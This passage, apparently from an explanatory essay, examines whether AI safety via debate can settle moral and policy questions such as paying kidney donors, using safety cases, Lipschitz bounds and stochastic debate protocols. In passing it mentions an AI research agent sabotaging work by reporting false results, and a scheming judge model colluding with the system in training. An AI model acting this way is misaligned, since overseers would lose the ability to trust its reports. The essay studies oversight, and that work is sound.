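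These differences hardly matter in the prime-counting debate. The judge's first guess at the number of primes may be wrong, but if she can test a single number correctly, M(H), the improved judge and arithmetic all give the same count. On the kidney question, their answers may differ. Completeness and soundness connect the verdict only with M(H), so linking it to the improved judge's answer or to the truth requires a further argument.

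### From the full procedure to the truth

The most detailed attempt at that argument is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in its intended setting. The paper sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

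The developer would have to show that the trained debaters play close to optimally, and that such play leads to correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. The error rate would also have to stay low while the agent is in use, and the remaining errors would have to be tolerable in that setting.

Nobody can test whether good play leads to correct answers by checking all the answers, because debate is meant for questions that people cannot check directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with the full procedure M, in which a human judge, or a model that simulates one, answers the questions at the end points. They make two claims:

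1. The answers from debate are the same as slightly perturbed outputs of M(H).
2. For most tasks, all slightly perturbed outputs of M(H) are true.

Perturbations matter because training only gets close to optimal play, so debate can reproduce M(H) only approximately. Suppose debate fails to approximate M(H) on 1% of questions, and on another 5% at least one slightly perturbed output is false. Then up to 6% of the answers can be wrong. A perfect protocol would eliminate the 1% of failures, but it would still give a false answer wherever M(H) is false.

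In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) states the assumption about M more briefly: M(H) is safe. He calls this "a lot to ask of M". Since M can learn about human judgment only by questioning H, it has to ask enough questions to average out random mistakes. Where H is systematically wrong, M has to reach the answer through other questions. For example, if Ruth misjudges the consent of people in debt, M might instead ask how many past donors in debt regretted their decision.

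In an online comment, Irving divides the safety of debate into the same two questions. The first is whether every perturbed version of the full computation is safe, and the second is whether training for debate produces one of those versions. He adds that if people are systematically biased, the full computation can be unsafe even before considering training.

Theorems can support only the claim that debate reproduces M(H). Buhl and colleagues say that a finished safety case should contain a proof of this claim for whichever protocol the developer uses. Such a proof can contain an error, as the first one for prover-estimator debate did, but mathematicians can find and fix the error without knowing anything about the judge. The same proof applies whether the judge is Maria or Daniel, who disagree about presumed consent, so it cannot show that either verdict is true.

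M(H) can be false even in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). If those physicists had judged a debate about the aether in 1880, a flawless protocol could have concluded that it exists, because that followed from their beliefs.

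### The evidence that the full procedure finds the truth

Buhl and colleagues base the claim that M(H) is mostly true on theoretical arguments and on experiments that researchers have yet to do. They first need to show that a tree of arguments is a good way of finding the truth, and they see two reasons to doubt that it is. People may know some things, such as which research ideas are promising, only from experience with many examples, and be unable to defend them step by step. A debater may also be able to defend a falsehood by using a word in different senses in different subclaims.

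In the kidney debate, a debater might get Ruth to agree that a donor in debt chooses "freely", in the sense that nobody forces him, and elsewhere that an offer cannot exploit someone who chooses "freely", in the sense that he has good alternatives. Both answers are reasonable, but together they don't show that the payment is free of exploitation. A judge who sees each question separately can miss the change in meaning. According to Buhl and colleagues, cross-examination prevents this trick, but the prover-estimator protocol in their sketch does not.

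The judges must also be competent. Random errors should cancel out over the course of training, so the danger is systematic error, which judges make in the same direction each time. Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics and comparing the judges' decisions with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers. For those questions, they would check whether the judgments look roughly reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. These checks would not reveal unidentified biases, and it is unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.

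If a model stands in for the judge, the developer must also show that the model represents human judgment faithfully. A scheming model could misrepresent it on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Their argument also requires M to be stable under small errors, but they leave the space for evidence of this stability blank. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques", although they are hopeful about improving it.

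Experiments with human evaluators may also overstate how well oversight works. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods of overseeing AI systems were effective. It found that the evaluators probably succeeded in part because they knew things that the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so a successful trial with weaker models is limited evidence that a method will work with stronger ones.

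### The exclusion of value judgments

Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a program that operates a computer should cache its context, and exclude questions that involve value judgments. They explain the restriction only indirectly. They consider the setting low-stakes partly because it is limited to questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias, and they think moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research.

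The exclusion fits Buhl and colleagues' argument, because moral bias would undermine the claim that M(H) is mostly true but not the proof that debate reproduces M(H). The exclusion does not imply that debate fails on moral questions, but a developer who cited this safety case to support an AI system's advice on kidney payments would be claiming more than they do.

Extending the case to moral questions would also require redefining what it is meant to establish. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so on the kidney question a system would count as honest only if one of the four rules were correct and the system chose it. Irving's condition that M(H) is safe raises a similar problem, even though it doesn't mention truth, because people who disagree about whether payments exploit donors will also disagree about whether advice in favour of payments is harmful.

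Some disputed judgments remain even when value judgments are left out. A year after the sketch, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, including three of the sketch's four authors, argued that research on AI safety itself contains many tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much an experiment on one model shows about whether a more capable model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Existing debate protocols break a task into subquestions and rely on a single person being able to answer each one clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of them. Breaking up the task still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard how far this holds in AI safety research as an open question.

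Experts who disagree about such an experiment can still agree that the model either is or is not pursuing its own goals. But Ruth and a critic may agree about every donor's income, debts and understanding of the operation, and still disagree about whether the payment exploits the donors.

### Whether debate only reflects preferences

Debate can change a judge's first reaction. In the vacation debate, Bali sounds better at first, but the news about the passport can turn the judge against it. A sceptic who says that debate on moral questions guarantees only faithfulness to the judge's preferences is therefore wrong if "preferences" means first reactions.

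The same can happen with a moral question. Suppose Alice writes out the full procedure for the kidney question, and its result is the public payment. Bob cannot win by appealing to Ruth's dislike of the idea. Under cross-examination, he has to find a faulty step or an answer that Ruth would not give. If there is none, Alice wins with a proposal that Ruth would have rejected at the start.

People's first answers about whether to allow payments for human organs can change when they learn more. *Sacred Values?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015) surveyed 3,417 US residents and found that information about the potential benefits of a regulated system raised support from 52% to 71%. Further analyses indicated that respondents were thinking about the specific details and not just reacting to being given information. However, the information was about benefits, whereas in a debate the other side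 could reply, so the result doesn't show how a debate would end.

Some people's views on a policy do not depend on its benefits. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed 2,666 US residents about paying kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payments regardless of how many extra transplants they would bring, while about 18% would switch to supporting them if the increase were large enough. Respondents especially objected to patients paying donors directly, which they considered unfair.

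Proving that payments save lives does not help a debater persuade someone firmly opposed to them. The debater needs a different premise that this person accepts, perhaps about fairness or about what people may do with their own bodies, and there may be none that would change the person's conclusion.

Irving and colleagues raise a further obstacle, belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. If Ruth sees where a premise leads, she may reject it to keep her original view. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote, training judges, or giving more weight to better judges. They also mention evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge instead of belief.

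In ethics, though, rejecting a premise because of what it implies can be reasonable. Someone who is certain that slavery is wrong has good reason to doubt any principle that would permit it, and the method of reflective equilibrium allows such revisions. M(H) depends only on whether Ruth accepts the premise, not on whether her reason is good.

The sceptic is right that everything rests on the judge's answers at the end points. If two judges H and H′ give the same answer to every question that M asks, then

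M(H) = M(H′),

however different their first reactions were. Suppose Tom has always supported payments but answers every end-point question as Ruth does. A debate with Tom as judge must end in the same verdict as a debate with Ruth. Conversely, a single disagreement at an end point can lead to opposite verdicts, as it did for Maria and Daniel, even if both judges start out against payments.

More deliberation does not always bring a judge closer to the answer she would give without her biases. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. Debates could become unbiased if the judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, but they could become more biased than the judge was at first if she happily accepts whatever reinforces it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves on the judge above some threshold of ability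 and makes matters worse below it, but they call this only an intuition and do not know which side of the threshold people are on.

Full deliberation can lead a judge further from the view an improved judge would hold, as it did with Ruth. Her first reaction, that donors should receive nothing, was fairly close to the improved judge's view that they should only be reimbursed for their costs. But in the full procedure, every line of argument about consent ended in a question that she answered with the wrong kind of donor in mind.

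### Preferences, beliefs and moral judgments

"Preferences" is also a poor name for many of the answers at the end points. In the kidney debate, the verifier might ask Ruth any of these questions:

| Question at an end point | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Would a payment of this size increase the number of transplants? | How people would respond |
| Would the agency keep to the waiting list? | How the agency would behave |
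| Does this donor understand the risks of the operation? | What the donor knows |
| Does a donor in debt consent freely? | The donor's alternatives, and what counts as free consent |
| Is it wrong to put a price on a kidney, even to save a life? | A moral judgment |

If Ruth says that payments would not increase the number of transplants, and they would, she has made a factual mistake and would presumably want it corrected. M could even take such answers from statistics instead of from Ruth, but she would still have to decide what counts as free consent and whether it is acceptable to pay for a kidney.

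The proponents' writings support this reading. In the 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues describe H as returning whether a statement is true or false. Irving and Askell propose asking people which statements are better or worse, and expect the answers to mix facts with values. Their examples of "better" statements include "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain". They also say that a model of what people want can't cleanly separate facts from values, because a rule about values has to refer to things in the world.

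UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* uses the sceptic's word, "preferences", for what human raters express about an AI system's outputs. But it also assumes that each output has a quality that people could know in theory, even if they cannot see it immediately, and it lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error. Merely liking one output more than another could not be an error in this sense.

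Even a purely moral answer can differ from a preference. If Ruth needed a kidney, she might want the country to allow payment for kidneys and still judge it wrong. The verifier queries her judgment. Some philosophers think moral judgments express attitudes and others think they state facts, but on either view Ruth can distinguish what she thinks is right from what she would like to happen.

The sceptic's claim should therefore be that a debate's verdict is faithful to whatever M derives from the judge's answers at the end points. Those answers reflect her factual mistakes as well as her values, and M combines them by a rule that somebody else may have written. If the rule gives more weight to the number of lives saved than Ruth would, she may reject the verdict even after hearing the whole argument.

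### What the proponents aimed to match

Irving and colleagues raised the problem of moral questions in their original paper. They had built a website where two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, and each debater may reveal only one pixel. In informal games, the researchers found that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play. But they acknowledged that a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They asked whether debaters could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments".

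As a test, the paper suggests choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring how the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. It lists experiments on moral questions with biased judges as future work and suggests that questions about fairness might be suitable. The phrase "initially wrong" implies a standard by which a first reaction can be mistaken, but the paper does not specify whether that standard is the judge's own improved view or a truth independent of the judge.

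Irving and Askell chose the improved judge. They describe human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. People often cannot say what they would choose after such reflection, because they are biased, lack specialist knowledge or cannot think through everything relevant. Irving and Askell imagine someone who has overcome these biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as necessary. Alignment could then mean giving "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". In the kidney example, an aligned system would recommend reimbursing donors for their costs.

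In a note, they distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in an objective and universal sense, even if most people disagree. They take no position on whether any actions are good in the second sense. Either way, they write, this sense of good "is not yet available as a target for AI training". Developers can collect people's answers, but nobody has a separate set of moral truths to train on.

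Debate is meant to approximate the improved judge by questioning the real one, and it deals with some human limitations better than others. It directly addresses the lack of time, because M can combine far more answers than anyone could think through alone. Debaters can make up for missing knowledge if the judge can check what they tell her. Bias is harder to correct, because someone has to expose it and the judge has to be willing to change her answer. Ruth's picture of a donor with savings would carry over into M(H) unless an argument drew her attention to it.

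Irving and Askell also doubt that the improved judge's answer is always well defined. Real moral judgments come from a messy mix of mental processes in which reasoning plays only a limited role. Removing Ruth's errors may not lead to a single, perfectly rational version of her. Her final view might depend on which bias she overcame first, or on whether she heard about the patients before the donors. Irving and Askell still think debate could work in such cases, since a conversation can persuade someone who relies partly on intuition and emotion. But they say only experiments can show whether it does.

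One of the experiments Irving and Askell propose is about discrimination in hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to employers, giving some applicants White-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a response to otherwise identical résumés. Irving and Askell suggest asking judges whether to call an applicant back and testing whether a few steps of debate reduce this effect. Researchers would not need to know which applicants deserve a call, because most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name.

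People disagree about whether it is acceptable to sell a kidney. Irving and Askell expect that individuals and cultures would still disagree about whether some actions are good or bad, even after unlimited time to reflect.

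## Split and unsure judges, and answers that say so

If people still disagree after unlimited reflection, a debate needs either one chosen judge or a way to represent many. The cross-examination protocol, in which Bob names one faulty entry in Alice's record, assumes that H always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol for a stochastic H, which answers each question yes with some fixed probability.

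In the conference version of the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the probability by modeling a human judgment as the answer of a person picked at random. If 55% of people find presumed consent to organ donation acceptable, H returns yes on that question with probability 0.55. Developers already treat ratings in much this way when they train language models on human feedback.

Different populations can have the same H. In one, 55% of people agree with Maria that the state may presume consent, 45% agree with Daniel that it may not, and nobody is unsure. In another, everyone is as unsettled as Clara and says yes 55% of the time, depending on which story comes to mind. A verifier who asks each person once cannot tell these populations apart.

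But a debate might affect them differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and those who started with less confidence gained more. The questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to ethics. If it does, a population of Claras would change their judgments more than a population of Marias and Daniels.

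We can spot judges like Clara by asking for their opinion after different statements in the debate, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If each new statement near the end still swings the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working.

The model also leaves out how one person's answers are related. Suppose a bill raises two questions, and half the population says yes to both while the other half says no to both, so half would accept the whole bill. But every query to H draws a new person, so the two answers are both yes only one time in four.

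### The stochastic protocol

Irving and colleagues left this kind of debate as an open problem in 2018. If a procedure involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes herself. Suppose M asks ten questions, one person in four would say yes to each, and Alice reports ten yeses. Each answer is plausible by itself, but all ten would come up together only about once in a million runs.

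The 2023 protocol prevents this by making Alice state probabilities and by taking the random draws out of her hands. Alice claims that M(H) outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. They go through the steps of M in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is a 1, given the earlier entries. For a routine step this is 0 or 1. For a question to H, it is her forecast of the share of people who would say yes.
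2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the next entry is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the verifier puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's number. Alice wins if they are close enough, and Bob wins if they are not.
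5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

Neither side can bias the joint draw on its own. Suppose Alice supplies 0.7 and Bob 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. This is below the stated probability of 0.55, so the entry is a yes. If either picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks. Each number comes from a separate copy of the debater, so neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's.

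Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the check with their review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study because it has a clear methodological flaw, and she gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would agree. Bob stops the debate, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the fraction who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4. She would lose if nearly everyone found it, even though that would support leaving the study out.

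### How close is close enough

The tolerance depends on how sensitive M is to small changes in opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much an output can change when the input changes. M is K-Lipschitz at H if, for every input x and every other oracle H′,

|P[M(H) = 1] − P[M(H′) = 1]| ≤ K · max |P[H(z) = 1] − P[H′(z) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all questions z. If M asks one question and outputs the answer, K is 1, because a change of one percentage point in opinion changes the chance of a yes by one point. In a long procedure, tiny changes can add up, and for a procedure of T steps K can be as large as a multiple of T.

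The conference paper contrasts two statistics about a population. The mean of everyone's answers barely moves if a few people misreport, but a single misreport can change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for the second kind of statistic, since estimates of what people think will always contain small errors.

The protocol needs the Lipschitz condition because Alice can misstate every forecast by an amount too small for Bob to prove. The record then looks like a run of M with a slightly different population. The protocol therefore sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the verifier rejects Alice's number if it differs from the sample by 1/(4d) or more. Bob can catch large lies, and the Lipschitz condition ensures that the small ones change the final probability by at most 1/150 in total.

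With these settings, the verifier accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 if Alice is honest, and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5 if Bob is honest. The exact fractions don't matter as long as the honest side's chance of winning is above 1/2 (Irving 2023, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*). Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes the result more reliable.

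For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. In the caffeine example, between about 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters would have to find the flaw. The number of human answers the verifier collects is

r = 192 · d² · ln 100 = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The paper doesn't give a base for "log", but it must be the natural logarithm for the proof to keep the chance of a misleading sample at 1/50. By comparison, an ordinary opinion poll of about a thousand people has a margin of error of three percentage points.

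This number is larger than it needs to be because the proof uses a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, would lower it to about 3.3 million for the same tolerance and error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those when in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which describes the Lean version, the check covers the protocol's correctness but not the space it needs, and it counts only queries to the oracle as time.

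The verifier needs the sample only if Bob stops the debate, and then only for a single step. The theorem's main result is that, for a fixed K, the sample size does not grow with the length of M. A developer could use a much smaller sample and a wider tolerance, but would lose part of the guarantee.

### Forecasting a moral disagreement

Alice and Bob debate the bill again, this time with raters drawn from a population that splits 55 to 45 on clause 212, which presumes consent. When M reaches this clause, Alice's winning move is to say 0.55. If Bob stops the debate, the raters confirm her number and she wins.

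Alice would have to say 0.55 whichever side is right. Suppose presuming consent is wrong, and she knows an argument that would persuade almost anyone who thought about it for a week. If the raters answer without that week of thought, a forecast of 0.05 loses. Bob, likewise, can win only by showing that Alice has the size of the majority wrong, not by showing that the majority reasons badly.

M could include the argument in the question, so that H gives the share of people who accept the clause after reading it. Alice would then forecast how many people the argument persuades, which might be a better number but is still a fact about the raters.

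The raters' opinions also decide who wins in the caffeine review, but researchers can check separately whether people who report a flaw there tend to be right, for example by using studies with known errors. Any such check for presumed consent would have to assume an answer to the moral question.

The forecast is still useful. A minister who reads that 55% of people would accept the clause learns that it is contested, which a single judge's yes would not show. But the protocol uses the forecast only to draw the next entry, and its final output is only yes or no.

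### When the split is 55 to 45

The theorem does not cover this bill. A probabilistic M decides a language L with oracle H if, for every question x,

- M(H) outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when x is in L;
- M(H) outputs yes with probability below 1/3 when x is not in L.

Suppose everyone accepts the other 299 clauses, so the verdict depends on clause 212 alone. M then outputs yes with probability 0.55, which satisfies neither condition, so the debate about the bill has no correct answer.

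The proof's inequalities still give a rough estimate of the outcome. At 55% support, an honest Alice gets a yes at least 52% of the time, whatever Bob does. If Bob is honest, any Alice gets a yes at most 62% of the time. The verdict is close to a random draw with the same odds as public opinion, so two debates about the same bill can end in opposite verdicts even if everyone is honest.

One remedy is to have M put clause 212 to 1,001 people and use the majority's answer. If 55% of the population would say yes, the majority says yes 99.9% of the time, so the bill now has a definite answer. But the answer also becomes more sensitive to small shifts in opinion, which raises K.

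K is the largest ratio between a change in the chance of a majority yes and the change in the population's support that causes it. We can estimate it with a normal approximation. When support is near 50%, the share of yes answers in a sample of 1,001 has a standard deviation of about 0.0158. Starting from 55% support, the ratio is largest when support falls to about 48%, which cuts the chance of a majority yes from 99.9% to about 12%. The chance falls by 0.88 and support falls by 0.0685, so K is about 12.8.

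The required sample grows with K²:

| How M decides clause 212 | Support | Chance of a yes | K | Tolerance | Human answers if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks one person | 55% | 55% | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| Majority of 1,001 people | 55% | 99.9% | 12.8 | 1/7,680 | 3.3 billion |
| Majority of 1,001 people | 50% | 50% | 25 | about 1/15,000 | 13 billion |

Running M directly on the clause would take 1,001 answers, while the debate could need more than three million times as many. The large constants are partly responsible, but smaller ones would not remove the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, the number of steps in M. When M takes the majority answer of T people on an evenly split question, K is about 0.8√T, so the protocol saves no effort however large the panel is.

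The designers also have to choose K before the debate starts, and a single K has to cover every question M might receive. They would need to know how closely people are divided on each bill to tell whether 13 is enough or 25 is needed.

Majorities work much better where people mostly agree. Suppose 99% of people accept each of the bill's 300 clauses, and M asks one person about each clause and requires 300 yeses. The chance of getting them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so M nearly always rejects the bill even though almost everybody accepts each clause. K is about 95, because raising support for each clause from 99% to 100% would raise the chance that M accepts the bill from 5% to 100%. If M instead asks 25 people about each clause and takes the majority, the bill passes almost every time and K falls to about 3.5. This redundancy, which Chen and colleagues also suggest, removes stray answers,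 but it can't change how closely people are split.

Another approach is to forbid arguments that depend on narrow majorities. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers support it. If Alice says two thirds do and the claim is false, Bob has a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says 50 out of 99 do, he may have to check all 50. In their protocol, Bob can point out that such a claim is too sensitive to errors, and Alice then loses even if her count is right.

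On clause 212, Alice would say that 551 of 1,001 raters accept it. If the majority were against the clause, at least 51 of those 551 answers would be false, and checking one of the 551 at random would find a false one about one time in eleven. Whether that is too sensitive depends on a limit the designers set. With an even closer split, Alice would lose whether she had to defend "the clause is acceptable" or "the clause is unacceptable", so the verdict would depend on how the question was worded.

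### Whether a majority is evidence

The case for following the majority is strongest if the question has a right answer and people tend to find it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which majority voting turns weakly good judgments into strong ones and weakly bad judgments into worse ones. If 1,001 people each independently have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% if each has a 45% chance.

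To apply Condorcet's theorem, we need to know how many people are right about clause 212, and a poll of how many say yes gives no information about that. A larger poll wouldn't help if people make the same mistake for the same reason.

Combining judges can help on questions with known answers. Among the group methods that Carro and colleagues tested, weighted voting gave human judges the highest accuracy, raising it from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of language-model judges.

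Letting judges talk to each other can also backfire. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted the right one, even when the correct judges had started out more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels. A developer who wants to use a majority as evidence therefore has to decide who sits on the panel and whether they confer, but moral questions have no answer key for checking which arrangement worked.

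### How much the choice of raters matters

The Lipschitz condition also limits how much M's output can change when one group of judges replaces another. If raters in two countries differ by at most δ in their probability of answering yes to any question M might send them, then the probability that M outputs yes differs between the countries by at most Kδ.

For the countries to get opposite verdicts that the theorem covers, the chance of a yes must be above 2/3 in one and below 1/3 in the other. The difference is then more than 1/3, so

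δ > 1/(3K).

If K is 1, the countries must differ by more than 33 percentage points on at least one question, but if K is 12.8, a difference of 2.6 points might be enough. The majority rule makes each country's verdict firmer, but it also allows smaller differences between countries to produce opposite verdicts.

The bound is useful for groups that differ slightly on many questions, but not for Maria and Daniel, who agree on 299 clauses and disagree completely on one. Because δ depends on the largest disagreement, it is 1 for them, and the bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Robustness, the condition that Chen and colleagues use, instead allows complete disagreement on a small fraction of the answers. The rule that requires only 270 acceptable clauses meets this condition.

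### Rewarding a justified "I don't know"

A system could also tell the user that a question is too contested or too hard to answer. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons for optimism. They propose telling the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance if the debater also convinces the judge that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could avoid any question by saying "I don't know".

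Their clearest case is a board game that may last longer than the debate. Alice and Bob have 100 moves to settle who would win with perfect play. Alice answers that the game will go on too long. They then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold on. Bob shows that the question was answerable if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, Alice has justified her answer.

A smaller example uses two trees of possible moves with a number at the end of each path. One player tries to reach a low number and the other a high one. They debate whether the result of perfect play is at most 4, but they may make only two moves, and some paths are three moves long.

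- In one tree, the low player can steer towards a 4 or a 2 within the limit. That proves the claim whatever lies on the longer paths, so a plea of ignorance fails.
- In the other, the low player can avoid the long path only by accepting a 10. The high player can therefore lead the game onto the long path and stop at the limit, which proves that two moves cannot settle the question. The true value is 5, and a longer debate would find it.

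Both cases have an answer, and the debaters only need more moves to reach it. Moral questions are sometimes like this. A debate about kidney payments might stall because nobody has yet worked out how payments would affect unpaid donation, and more time or research could settle it. But if Maria and Daniel have heard every argument and still disagree, a longer debate may not bring them to agree.

The stochastic protocol suggests another form of honest answer. The system could report Alice's forecast and say that the question falls between 1/3 and 2/3, instead of drawing a yes or no with probability 0.55. Raters could check this like any other forecast. The user would learn that people are split, but not whether that is because the question is hard, some of them are mistaken, or there is no single right answer.

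### Options too different to compare

Irving and colleagues also apply the rule to their vacation example. Alice could say that no confident answer is possible because trips to Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To defeat her, Bob would need an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. One advantage can offset another if the judge considers the two incomparable.

Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of incommensurable values, which no common scale can measure. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth might think two of the rules for kidney donors are incomparable. A public payment would save more lives, but repaying only the donors' costs would put no pressure on people in debt. She may know all the facts and still find no rate at which to trade lives saved against pressure on people in debt.

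In the simplest vacation debate, Alice has to name a destination that the judge prefers to every other. Suppose the two best options, Bali and Alaska, are incomparable, meaning the judge prefers neither to the other. Then no destination passes the test, and Alice loses whatever she names, because Bob can always counter with one of those two. The designers could relax the test so that Alice only has to name a destination that the judge ranks below no other. But then Bali and Alaska both pass, so the debate can eliminate worse options but can't choose between these two.

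A judge who must say yes or no also cannot report that two options are incomparable. If Ruth tosses a coin in such cases, her answers look the same as those of a divided population. M would have to query her separately on whether she thinks the options can be ranked at all.

Philosophers test whether two options are exactly equal by improving one slightly. Suppose the traveller ranks neither Bali nor Alaska above the other, and the flight to Bali then becomes 50 dollars cheaper. If the trips were exactly equal, the traveller should now prefer Bali, so if the traveller still can't choose, the trips were not equal. Bob could use this test to show that two options are merely tied. But it can't distinguish real incomparability from doubt, because a traveller who doesn't know which trip is better might also be unable to choose after the discount.

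The 2018 rule also makes incomparability too easy to prove if the judge applies it literally. Suppose Ruth cannot weigh the dignity of donors against the number of lives saved. Alice can then offset any advantage that Bob names by mentioning dignity, whether the payments would save one life a year or ten thousand. Many people who cannot say exactly how much dignity is worth would still say that ten thousand lives outweigh a small affront to it. The rule needs to let Bob ask how large an advantage is and combine several advantages into one package.

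### If "nobody can know" always wins

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debaters could admit ignorance too often or too rarely. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, but developers would notice this failure. They might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer where it should have admitted ignorance and the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

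Pleading ignorance is especially easy in ethics, because a debater can truthfully say that thoughtful people have disagreed for centuries on almost any controversial question. If the judge accepts this as sufficient, the plea wins every time, but if the judge never accepts it, debaters have to give confident answers to questions that may not have answers.

Disagreement alone is a poor criterion, because people have also disagreed about slavery. A stricter rule would require Alice to identify the premise the two sides disagree about, and let Bob show that one side relies on a factual mistake or contradicts its own other views. On clause 212, Alice would point to whether silence can count as consent, and Bob would have to find something that Maria or Daniel has overlooked. If he fails, Alice has shown more than that people disagree, but the judge still has to decide what counts as a contradiction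 and when Bob has searched enough.

If human judges turn out to be too weak for some class of questions, Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." This is convincing when it is safe to wait for a better answer.

### Falling back on inaction

Irving and Askell consider an AI system aligned if it recognizes what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work out however the uncertainty resolves. If a question hinges on a disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable regardless of the disagreement, or hand the question back to people for further deliberation. When a decision might be catastrophic, people can delay it and gather more data.

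They recognize that waiting is not always possible. If a car's brakes fail, the driver may not know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle, but has to pick one immediately. For long-term safety, however, they believe inaction is usually a safe fallback. It may not be the best choice, but it matches what would have happened without a powerful AI system.

In public policy, though, inaction leaves the current law in place. Suppose two countries are both split 55 to 45 on presumed consent, and in both the system declines to recommend a rule. In the country that already presumes consent, hospitals keep taking organs from people who never registered an objection, as Maria would want. In the country that requires explicit consent, they keep leaving those organs unused, as Daniel would want. The same honest answer leads to opposite outcomes, and in each country the losing side can reasonably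 object that a decision has been made.

Delay can also do harm. While a country deliberates about paying kidney donors, patients on the waiting list die, and payments might have saved some of them. But if payments would exploit people in debt, the delay protects those people. Whether waiting is the cautious option therefore depends on the answer to the disputed question.

A narrower form of Irving and Askell's claim still holds despite this objection. An AI system that stays silent adds no harm compared with a world without it, while a mistaken recommendation to a government could do a lot of harm. That is a good reason for the system to hold back when it is unsure, but not a reason to think the existing rule is neutral or fair.

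The fallback of leaving things as they are when people disagree also gives an advantage to those who favour the existing rule. They only have to show that people still disagree, not that the rule is right, and they can help prolong the disagreement. The debate's designer could offset this by requiring the same justification for keeping a rule as for replacing it.

If there is an action that both sides can accept, taking it avoids the problem. On organ donation, the government could require every adult to record a decision when renewing an identity card. Maria might accept this because more people would register as donors, and Daniel might accept it because nobody would have to presume what a person wanted. But hospitals would still need a rule for people who died before recording a decision.

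## Dividing a moral or policy question into parts

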